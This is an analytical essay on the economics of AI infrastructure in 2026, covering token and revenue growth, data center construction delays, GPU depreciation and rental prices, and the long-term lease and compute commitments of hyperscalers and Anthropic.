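Available counts show token use growing quickly. OpenRouter handled about 250 trillion tokens a month in mid-2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported that by early November it was handling 193.6 trillion a week, more than three times the earlier rate. Google's 330-fold growth over two years is about 18-fold a year, also well above the 7.5-fold that chip owners need.

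But that threshold applies to tasks of a fixed difficulty, and many of the new tokens come from small models, which need less computing per token. Spending is a better guide to computing use than token counts, at least for open-weight models, whose prices stay close to the cost of running them. OpenRouter's paid spending rose 7.6-fold between January and November, while its tokens rose 44-fold. Even the 7.6-fold rise overstates the growth of the whole market, since some of OpenRouter's new customers used to buy AI elsewhere.

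Revenue at the largest AI developers covers more of the market. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing of November 2. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. Slower percentage growth would be normal for a company of that size, but the growth rates imply that the dollar increase also fell, from about $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion.

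Even so, growth of 47 percent a quarter compounds to 4.7-fold a year, almost twice as fast as the growth in chip sales. Anthropic lost $567 million from operations that quarter and blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Companies pay a premium for short contracts when spare capacity is hard to find.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated this growth. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts' forecasts were more accurate but still too low.

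That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a glut. However, Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, who are ordering the data centers, had been slightly too optimistic. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of chip use, since a company can increase it by charging more.

### Where customers are holding back

Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (August 2026) reported that rising costs were leading companies to limit their use of AI and look for cheaper models. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that customers seemed much more interested in price than before.

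According to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026), the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell about 41 percent from its March peak, from $1.15 to 68 cents. The share of their use that went to the most advanced models dropped from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. The top 1 percent of spenders, who provide about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August.

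Although these companies spent less, prices had been falling by roughly 8 to 10 percent a month, so they probably used about as many tokens per employee in August as in July. But they were also moving to smaller models, so their use of compute may have fallen slightly. The drop in spending could be temporary, since it covers only one month, but it came from the customers who matter most to the two companies' revenue.

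Developers have moved further toward open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that these models handled about 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, and Tunguz put their share at 69 percent by mid-2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reported that in the last week of November, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled 166 trillion tokens and American models 14 trillion. That count can't cover the whole market, because 14 trillion tokens would leave almost no room for ChatGPT's billion users.

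Large companies are a different market. YipitData, which tracks companies that buy AI through cloud services, found that token prices fell only 6 percent between January and the end of May 2026. According to CFi.CN, OpenRouter's data suggest that large firms tend to keep the money they save, while growing companies that build their products around AI use the savings to do more with AI. In that case, demand will respond more strongly to price if AI start-ups keep growing, and more weakly if the stock market slump cuts off their funding.

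Spending on Anthropic's Fable 5 has plateaued, which fits the same pattern of caution. If customers settle for smaller models, they can use far more tokens while their need for chips barely grows.

### How much capacity is coming

Supply is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Chip sales, measured in computing power, grew about sixfold that year, after ChatGPT's release, according to Epoch AI, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is still fast, and a single site can add a lot of computing power. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion is due to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

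The Morgan Stanley forecast that MacCarthy cites implies that about a tenth of demand will go unmet in 2027 and a fifth in 2028, when demand is forecast to be 86 gigawatts and supply 68.

Cloud companies also describe demand as strong. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in mid-2026 that "the demand we already have for 2028 is striking", as quoted by Tunguz. Sellers of computing have an interest in saying so, but the rise in chip rents that Phillips reports also indicates that compute is scarce, because customers have no reason to pay higher rents if capacity is plentiful.

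### Moratoria and late projects

Builders may also deliver less than they plan. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that the research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 gigawatts of data center capacity to open in the US that year but counted only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centers would be late or canceled.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject the claim quoted in their title. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own forecasts of data center construction to investors. Using satellite images, they found that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for sites hyperscalers build themselves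 and by less than 5 percent for sites developers rent out.

They attribute the difference to announcements that were never credible. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was considering requests from large users to connect more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record electricity demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of that to be phantom data centers. Developers can announce a project without land, financing or equipment, and canceling such a project doesn't reduce the supply customers were going to get.

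Some serious projects are late as well. The neocloud Nebius promised 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running in mid-December. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that its New Mexico campus would be ready in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029. The campus depends on a new gas pipeline. After the state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, federal regulators opened a longer review.

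By mid-2026, local opposition had barely affected the near-term supply of data centers. At least 12 states had considered bills to pause construction, and at least four Indiana counties had adopted moratoria, but none of those counties had a data center. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, though developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. Knuhtsen and colleagues think opposition rarely stops a well-funded project but can delay one by months.

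The local votes against data centers in November came five months after that assessment and will probably affect sites planned for 2028 and later more than those already under construction. SynMax's satellite data on uncleared land suggest that delays will be worse in 2027. SemiAnalysis could be right about 2026 and SynMax about 2027.

Delays make a glut less likely in the next year or two, but they don't permanently remove the capacity. Developers who withdraw a proposal often refile it in a friendlier county. Manufacturers of large electrical equipment have three to four years of orders waiting, so when one buyer drops out, the next takes its place. Much of the capacity that misses 2027 will therefore open in 2028 or 2029, when today's customers may need less of it.

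### How a shortage could become a surplus

For now, customers want more compute than owners can supply. But the shortage Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2028 would disappear if demand were 21 percent lower than projected. The bank expects demand to grow 54 percent that year. If it grew 20 percent instead, it would reach 67 gigawatts, just below the forecast supply of 68 gigawatts, even without unexpected gains in algorithmic efficiency.

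Algorithms improving faster than forecast could have the same effect. Suppose the forecast assumes that compute per task will fall threefold a year, but it falls 3.4-fold in each of the next two years. If the number of tasks matches the forecast, demand in 2028 would be 67 gigawatts. The difference between 3 and 3.4 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any published estimate of efficiency gains.

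The table shows demand in 2028 if compute per task falls fivefold a year instead of the expected threefold, and prices fall with it. The result depends on how much more customers would buy at the lower prices (the price elasticity of demand), which nobody has measured for the whole market.

| Price elasticity of demand | Demand in 2028 | Compared with 68 gigawatts of supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra use) | 31 gigawatts | 37 too many |
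| 0.7 | 63 gigawatts | 5 too many |
| 1.0 | 86 gigawatts | 18 too few |
| 1.1 | 95 gigawatts | 27 too few |

Estimates of elasticity from OpenRouter fall on both sides of about 0.8, the point where the shortage turns into a surplus. The 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues measured between hosts would keep data centers full, but the elasticity for the whole market is lower, perhaps by a lot. Elasticity could be higher over two years than in the day-to-day data, because customers have more time to find new uses.

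The delay between ordering a site and opening it adds to the risk. A company that orders a gigawatt site in December 2026 will open it around the start of 2029, after the last year in Morgan Stanley's forecast. Today's high rents and waiting lists are good evidence that sites opening now will find customers, but much weaker evidence for a site that will open after two more years of better algorithms and new construction.

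## How long AI chips stay worth running

A data center that opens into a weak market can still repay its owner if its chips earn money for long enough. Most big buyers assume a server will be useful for five or six years, while critics think three is closer for AI chips. The two sides partly mean different things by "useful", because a chip can work perfectly and be worth running long after it has stopped earning enough to justify its price.

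### What a longer life does to profit

Companies spread the price of a chip over its useful life, usually counting an equal amount as an expense each year, which accountants call straight-line depreciation. Suppose a company pays $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server, and the chip earns $20,000 a year after running costs.

| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $6,667 | $13,333 |
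| Yearly profit, years 1–3 | $13,333 | $6,667 |
| Total profit after three years | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Recorded value after three years | $20,000 | $0 |
| Yearly profit, years 4–6 | $13,333 | $20,000 |

Total profit over six years is $80,000 either way, and the company pays the same cash on the same day. Assuming a longer life only moves profit from later years to earlier ones. But if a company buys more chips every year, most of its chips are always new, so a long assumed life raises its reported profit until the growth stops.

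Assuming too long a life for a chip also inflates its recorded value, and the accounts may take a while to correct this. As the accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, US rules have a company write equipment down only if the total cash it expects from the equipment falls below its recorded value, and the company usually tests whole groups of assets together. After three years, the chip above is recorded at $20,000. If its owner now expects $7,000 a year for three more years, the total is $21,000 and the owner writes off nothing, even though a buyer who wanted a 15 percent annual return would pay only about $16,000 for the same income.

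### What the companies assume

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the server lives that five companies give in their latest annual reports. In the table, Oracle's figure is from its fiscal 2025 report, and Nebius's is from a 2025 comparison by theCUBE Research.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change | Stated reason or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Some cut from six to five, January 2025 | Faster technology development, especially in AI; added $1.4 billion to 2025 depreciation |
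| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in its fiscal 2026 report | |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in its 2025 report | |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most raised to 5.5, January 2025 | A review of useful lives; took $2.92 billion off 2025 depreciation |
| Oracle | Six years | Raised from five, fiscal 2025 | |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five, January 2023 | Took $20 million off 2023 expenses |
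| Nebius | Four years (2025) | | |

None of the five reports Sean read has a separate line for AI chips. The companies group them with other servers and sometimes network equipment, so a six-year figure may be reasonable for ordinary machines but too long for AI servers.

Amazon has most visibly changed its estimate of how long servers last. It raised the estimate from four years to five in 2022, citing improvements in its hardware, software and data center designs, and then to six in 2024. The second change cut that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. In 2025, Amazon moved some of the equipment back to five years, which reversed less than half of that reduction.

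Meta lengthened its estimate of useful life on the same day Amazon shortened its own. The two decisions could both be right, because Amazon rents chips to customers who can leave for newer ones, while Meta uses its chips itself and can move old ones to less demanding work. However, Hudson Labs shows from Meta's annual report that the change also raised the company's 2025 net income by $2.59 billion. Meta (2025) told investors only that it had completed an assessment, which outsiders can't see.

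Even with equipment costs spread over long lives, depreciation at Amazon's cloud business rose from 15 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 19 percent a year later.

### Burry's accusation

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of overestimating how long their equipment lasts. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. That would overstate Oracle's 2028 profit by 26.9 percent and Meta's by 20.8 percent, according to *The Useful Life Question*.

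Burry's $176 billion correction comes to about $59 billion a year. *Big tech’s $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* (Elder) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet will book more than $680 billion of depreciation over four years, or about $170 billion a year. The correction would add about a third to that, though part of it applies to Amazon, which the forecast leaves out.

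Burry called the practice "one of the most common frauds of the modern era". That charge is hard to support because the companies publish the useful lives they use and, in several cases, the effect of each change, so an investor can redo the calculation with a shorter life. Elder makes the better criticism that the companies give very little information about how they arrive at their estimates.

Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument by the analyst Brightman, who estimates that AI hardware has a useful life of about three years. Brightman counts a machine as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and the yearly share of its purchase price. This test is stricter than the shut-down rule, which ignores the purchase price.

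Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied to this kind of criticism in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Better software does raise an old chip's output, but it usually speeds up new chips too and lowers the price of an answer, so the old chip earns more only if demand grows faster than efficiency. Nadella's defense of long useful lives therefore depends on demand growing that fast, through the Jevons paradox or for other reasons.

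Rajgopal accepts neither side's argument as it stands. An old chip that still works doesn't prove that the company spread its cost correctly, and even if it did, the investment may still earn too little. Replacing chips quickly doesn't prove that the old ones had lost their value, either.

### Chips rarely wear out

Physical failure is a small part of the problem. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, an Nvidia chip from 2016, in September 2026. Microsoft's Azure had retired the V100 a year earlier, eight years after that chip's launch. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. Counting from launch somewhat overstates how long the chips ran, because the clouds kept installing each model after its launch.

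The 9 percent annual failure rate that critics often cite is based on interruptions to Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, not on permanent chip failures. The run used 16,384 H100s and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of the stops. Most memory errors clear after a restart, and the chip stays in use.

Zeoli prefers replacement records from Delta, a US supercomputer. Its operators replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only two failed cards in 146 days, but even if the true rate were three times as high, about 86 percent of H100s would survive six years.

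### What customers pay for an old chip

Rents are a better test of a chip's economic life, because they show what customers will pay for an old chip when they could rent a new one. Each month SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 buyers, sellers and other market participants about H100 rental prices, and reports the middle half of the prices they give. The midpoint of that range for a one-year contract fell from $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 21 percent a year.

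The rental price of an H100 rose 38 percent in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026, though most people in the market had expected it to fall faster as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed H100s at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, and some signed contracts that run through 2028. An H100 first rented out in 2023 and covered by one of the 2028 contracts will have been rented for about five years.

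Rental prices for Blackwell chips rose even faster. Tunguz (2026) reported $4.08 an hour in the spring, up from $2.75 two months earlier. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three.

### Why the price indexes disagree

By late 2026 several companies were publishing rental prices for AI chips, and their figures differed widely. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) takes the median of the hourly prices that cloud companies post. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives prices "implied" by the market without naming their source. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers an index of completed rentals at neoclouds. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, compares rental prices for the B200, a Blackwell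 chip, from SemiAnalysis and the index company Ornn.

| Chip | Posted hourly price, early November | Implied price, November 28 | Other readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | $1.94 | | |
| H100 (2022) | $3.92 | $2.95 | $2.74 on completed rentals, mid-October |
| H200 (2023) | $4.61 | $6.88 | |
| B200 (2024) | $7.99 | $9.52 | Early December: $8.92 (Ornn), $6.62 (SemiAnalysis) |

Much of the gap comes from the difference between advertised prices and what customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised rental price of an H100 was $3.53, 29 percent more than customers were paying on completed rentals. Some advertised chips also can't be rented. Only 30 percent of the H100 listings in Sarı's catalog, and 15 percent of the B200 listings, showed confirmed availability.

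Average rental prices also depend on how an index weights providers. Sarı counts each cloud company equally, the completed-rentals index gives more weight to bigger rentals, and SemiAnalysis gives more weight to hyperscalers in its composite index, which mixes contract and hourly prices. Hyperscalers can be very expensive. Sarı found H200s listed at $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, and $13.78 at Azure. Some of that gap comes from differences between servers, because Sarı's index groups together every version sold under one name.

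Prices can even rise for one contract length while falling for another. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page shows the H100 composite at $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose 38 percent. Providers usually let chips sell out rather than change their hourly list prices, so the composite did not reflect the shortage of hourly H100s, which had sold out by February.

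Ornn recorded a 40 percent rise in the B200's price over three months, from $6.38 to $8.92, while SemiAnalysis recorded a 20 percent rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026), on the Chinese site CFi.CN, also gives the Ornn figures, but it and the Ukrainian article appear to draw on the same TechCrunch report, so they count as one measurement.

### Signs of a turn

The market for long-term chip rentals was weakening at the end of 2026. On November 30, The Information reported falling rental rates and unsold servers. A few days later, according to Faisal (2026) in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, it reported that AI start-ups were reselling chip time they had rented but could not use, and that prices for multi-year rentals were falling. SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

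Part of this is due to new US limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, which freed chips for other customers. Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, estimated that the limits freed perhaps a gigawatt, too little to cause a glut. Ornn saw one small dip in hourly prices when the rules took effect.

Hourly prices can hold steady while multi-year prices fall, because a customer who needs chips today pays the current shortage price and a customer signing for three years pays roughly the average rent that both sides expect over that period. Sarı's data fit this explanation. In early November, the median reserved price of a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, was $5.02 an hour, 46 percent below the hourly price, compared with a gap of 17 percent for the H100. The B300 gap exaggerates the expected fall, since the reserved and hourly medians come from different sets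 of providers and customers normally get a discount for committing. Still, multi-year prices are better evidence of a chip's working life than hourly prices are.

### Rents against a six-year schedule

The rents provide a check on the six-year assumption for the H100. The next table starts with the 2023 contract price of $3.05 and reduces it by 21 percent a year, the rate of decline before the shortage. It uses the $40,000 chip price from the earlier example and Patel and Nishball's hosting estimate of $0.32 an hour, and assumes that customers rent the chip all year. The last column shows the chip's recorded value if the company depreciated it in proportion to the chip's earnings.

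| Year | Rent per hour | Earnings after running costs | Recorded value at year end, straight-line | Recorded value at year end, in step with earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.05 | $23,900 | $33,300 | $28,000 |
| 2 | $2.41 | $18,300 | $26,700 | $18,800 |
| 3 | $1.90 | $13,900 | $20,000 | $11,800 |
| 4 | $1.50 | $10,400 | $13,300 | $6,600 |
| 5 | $1.19 | $7,600 | $6,700 | $2,700 |
| 6 | $0.94 | $5,400 | $0 | $0 |

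Six years is a defensible life for the chip, since it would still be worth running in its sixth year even on the old downward trend. Equal yearly charges are harder to defend, because the chip earns 71 percent of its income in the first three years, when straight-line depreciation charges only half its cost. After three years, the company's books would value the chip at $20,000, instead of about $11,800 if the charges followed income. Zeoli likewise argues that no hyperscaler's depreciation schedule reflects how early a chip earns its income. Burry could therefore be right that current profits are too high even if every company has estimated its chips' lifespans correctly.

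Brightman's stricter test gives an answer between those of the two camps. The H100 has to earn $1.31 an hour to cover depreciation over six years ($0.76), running costs ($0.32) and a 10 percent cost of capital (about $0.23). On the old trend, its rent would drop below $1.31 in the fifth year.

By April 2026 the actual midpoint price for a one-year H100 contract was $2.40 an hour, 60 percent above the trend. At March's $2.35, a three-year-old H100 recorded at $20,000 would earn back its remaining value in under 14 months. The A100 is weaker evidence but covers a longer period. It was six years old in 2026, and cloud companies were posting a median price of $1.94 an hour for it. Even if customers paid half that, it would cover its running costs about three times over.

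A flood of new chips would be a harder test. If rents had fallen as fast as chip price-performance improves, 49 percent a year, an H100 that started at $3.05 an hour would rent for $0.92 in its fourth year and $0.62 in its fifth. An owner paying market rent for data center space would switch it off after four years, because the chip's rent would no longer cover running costs of about $0.72 an hour. An owner with its own building could run it for six years and would earn back its $40,000 price in a little over two, before interest, because the H100's rents started high. The owner renting space would still be about $500 short of recovering that price when it switched the chip off.

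Buyers in 2026 must recover a higher price. The CFi.CN article estimates that a cloud company recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months. Cao and colleagues gave a price of $600,000 for an eight-chip server, or $75,000 a chip. At Ornn's rent of $8.92 an hour, covering that price would take more than 11 months, even if customers rented the chip every hour and running it cost nothing. Most large buyers also sign multi-year contracts at lower rents. Over six years the owner needs an average of about $1.80 an hour before interest, 73 percent below the SemiAnalysis reading, so the margin is wide unless rents collapse early.

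### When scarce power retires a working chip

An owner with spare electricity keeps an old chip as long as the rent it earns covers its running costs. At a site with no spare electricity, each old chip takes power that a newer one could use, so the owner gains by replacing it once a new chip would earn more from the same kilowatt, after subtracting the new chip's purchase price.

Eight-chip servers use about 10 kilowatts with H100s and about 14 with B200s. The table uses the late November implied price for the H100 and the lower of the two December readings for the B200. It spreads the B200's $75,000 cost over five years and leaves out interest.

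| Per hour | H100 already installed | New B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2.95 | $6.62 |
| Running cost | $0.32 | $0.35 |
| Purchase price still to recover | $0 | $1.71 |
| Left over per chip | $2.63 | $4.56 |
| Power per chip | 1.25 kW | 1.75 kW |
| Left over per kilowatt | $2.10 | $2.61 |

The owner should replace the H100 even though it is profitable. Replacing the chips in a 10-megawatt hall would add about $44 million a year, before the cost of refitting the hall and the rent lost during the work.

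Whether to replace an older chip depends heavily on the rent the owner expects over the new chip's life. A B200 has to average about $5.75 an hour to be a better choice than an H100 that rents for $2.95. If the B200's owner could lock in only $5.02, the reserved price of the newer B300, keeping the H100 would be better. The same was true in the spring, when Blackwell chips rented for $4.08 and H100s for $2.35. Rajgopal adds that new chips are not drop-in replacements and may need new buildings, power and cooling, which gives owners of older data centers another reason to wait.

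In a boom, high rents keep an old chip profitable for longer, but its owner may still replace it early to free scarce power for a newer one. The old chip can keep working elsewhere if the owner sells it to someone with spare electricity. In a glut, power is no longer scarce, so the owner keeps the old chip until it can't cover its running costs. A company that replaces its chips after four years may be doing so because business is good, so early replacement alone is poor evidence for Burry's claim.

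### Why rents rose while AI became more efficient

H100 rents rose by 38 percent while the compute needed for a given task was probably falling about threefold a year. This is evidence against the view that better algorithms make old chips worthless within a year or two. Demand grew faster than efficiency and new supply combined, at least for those months. SemiAnalysis attributes this demand to AI agents and image and video generation. AI developers also renewed their contracts for old H100 clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

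Along with customer demand, a jump in memory prices in January 2026 contributed to the shortage. First-quarter contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the parts, and some chip owners delayed or abandoned new installations because they no longer expected high enough returns.

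When new servers become more expensive, the chips already in use become more valuable. Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an H100 and has to rent for $6.00 an hour to repay its buyer. Customers will then pay up to about $2.00 an hour for an H100. If higher memory prices mean the new chip has to rent for $7.20, the H100 can rent for up to about $2.40, even though demand for computing has not grown.

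The timing doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range rose from $1.70 to about $1.78 between October and January, so almost nine-tenths of the increase came after memory prices jumped. But Anthropic's annualized revenue also nearly tripled in that quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion, and SemiAnalysis thinks demand for H100s was already firm in late 2025. Because both pressures arrived in the same weeks, the rise is good evidence that chips can hold their value through rapid efficiency gains when supply is short, but much weaker evidence that they would in a normal market.

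Expensive credit probably mattered less. Phillips expects rising borrowing costs to make AI costlier to provide. Raising the interest rate from 8 to 12 percent on a $75,000 B200 repaid over five years adds about $0.23 an hour, or roughly 9 percent, to the rent its buyer needs. Credit would matter more if lenders refused to finance new servers, because existing chips would then have less competition.

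When memory gets cheaper, this support for old chips will weaken. The owner of an H100 bought in 2023 has probably recovered its cost by now and can accept a lower rent. Someone who buys a server at 2026 prices would have to compete with later buyers who paid less for the same machine.

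## Fifteen-year leases and who would bear the loss

A chip's owner usually recovers its cost within about six years or not at all. The building takes much longer to pay off, so someone has to commit to paying for it after the first chips are obsolete. If customers need less computing than companies planned for, the loss falls first on whoever made that commitment.

### Why lenders want long leases and tenants want short ones

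A developer who borrows most of the cost of a data center repays the loan out of rent. Lenders therefore want a tenant with good credit to sign for about as long as the loan lasts, often 10 to 20 years. American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk*). But AI chips need replacing much sooner, so hyperscalers now ask for shorter first terms with options to renew. GlobeSt (2026) reports that the new leases often last five years.

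The 200-megawatt campus described earlier costs $2.6 billion without its chips. A developer who wants to earn 8 percent on that over 15 years needs rent of about $304 million a year, assuming the tenant pays for upkeep. That is $152 a month per kilowatt of computing capacity, below the record asking rent of $196 that CBRE reported.

A 15-year lease lasts through two or three generations of chips. If the tenant stops needing the building after six years, it still owes nine years of rent, or $2.7 billion, which is more than the cost of the building and its power connection. The tenant can recover some of that by subletting. Suppose market rents have halved by then, and the landlord borrowed 75 percent of the cost at 7 percent interest and repays $214 million a year for 15 years. The table shows who loses money over the remaining nine years.

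| Terms of the lease | Tenant loses | Landlord loses | Lender loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | $1.37 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Six years | Nothing | $0.81 billion | $0.56 billion |
| Six years, and the tenant guarantees the loan payments | $0.56 billion | $0.81 billion | Nothing |

The total loss is the same in every row. With a six-year lease and no guarantee, the landlord can't cover the loan payments once rents have fallen by 30 percent, so few lenders would accept such a lease. The usual compromise, similar to the last row, is a short lease with a residual value guarantee, in which the tenant promises to pay the difference if it leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed amount.

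### What the hyperscalers have promised

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had promised $969 billion in future lease payments, according to the credit rating agency Moody's. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun. Under accounting rules, a lease becomes a liability only when the landlord hands over the building, so the $662 billion was not on the companies' balance sheets. It equaled 113 percent of the five companies' debt as Moody's measures it.

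Even after a short lease begins, a company's accounts may leave out much of its potential cost. Under US rules, the company counts rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which means a chance of more than about 70 percent, and counts a payout on the guarantee only if it will probably leave. A company that thinks it has a 60 percent chance of renewing can therefore leave out both, although it will have to pay the rent if it renews and may have to pay on the guarantee if it leaves.

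IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that Moody's warned of a "material" deterioration in the credit of companies that use these leases, which put it at odds with S&P. Companies disclose the leases in footnotes, but Moody's says the disclosures may not show the full picture.

The commitments have grown since Moody's counted them. Microsoft's off-balance-sheet lease commitments rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to the financial news service 9fin. 9fin puts off-balance-sheet commitments at $2.7 trillion for a wider group of companies that includes Nvidia and SpaceX, but that total isn't comparable with Moody's because it also counts orders for chips and other supplies.

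Oracle has the longest lease commitments for its size. It reported $248 billion of leases not yet begun on November 30, 2025, up from $100 billion a quarter earlier, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. Nearly all were for data centers and cloud capacity, and they generally run for 15 to 19 years, TechRadar reports, citing the company's filing. Spread evenly over 17 years, the leases would come to $14.6 billion a year. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue was $7.4 billion in the quarter it reported in September 2026, a rate of about $30 billion a year.

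Customers have signed up for a lot of that capacity. In September, Oracle (2026) had $664 billion of contracted revenue still to come. In June, Oracle (2026) said that customers had prepaid for or would supply $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts. If AI needs fewer chips than expected, those customers lose money on the hardware. But unless their contracts last as long as Oracle's leases, Oracle will have to find new customers for the buildings or pay the rent itself.

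### What Anthropic can't cancel

AI developers have made similar commitments with much less income. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing of November 10, 2026 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

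Anthropic owes three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

| Cloud company | Minimum spending | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | None reported; it pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix it |
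| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |

These take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for capacity even if it doesn't use it, make up about 31 percent of the total. Other agreements may also require payment for unused capacity, according to the filing. But some large deals are easy to leave. Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's Colossus data center costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could give notice and pay about $3.75 billion instead of the $37.5 billion due from December 2026 onward. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, could also withdraw the capacity on the same notice.

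Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than the company itself has. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to 15 percent of what it owes in the 12 months after September.

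Whether Anthropic can pay depends on how fast its revenue grows. Its obligations average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, while its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. If revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47 percent a quarter, it would pass $117 billion a year within six months. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be short by about $49 billion a year, before paying its staff. Its cash, short-term investments and unused credit totaled $146.7 billion at the end of September, which would cover that gap for about three years.

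Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei says the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so revenue should turn out higher nine times out of ten if the forecast is well calibrated. A price war could make the forecast wrong, and it would reduce revenue without reducing the minimum payments.

### Hyperion: a four-year lease with a long guarantee

Meta's Hyperion campus shows that a tenant can sign a short lease and still keep most of the long-term risk. Meta can rent the campus for up to 20 years in five four-year leases, deciding each time whether to renew. The venture that owns the campus borrowed $27 billion, about 90 percent of the cost, at 6.58 percent interest.

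Lichtenberg reports that Meta has disclosed leases starting in 2029 with a first commitment of about $12.3 billion, and a residual value guarantee with a threshold of $28 billion. These are almost certainly the Hyperion leases, because the threshold is close to the venture's $27 billion debt. The rent would be about $3.1 billion a year. Repaying the debt over 20 years at 6.58 percent takes about $2.5 billion a year, so the rent covers it with some left over for the owners.

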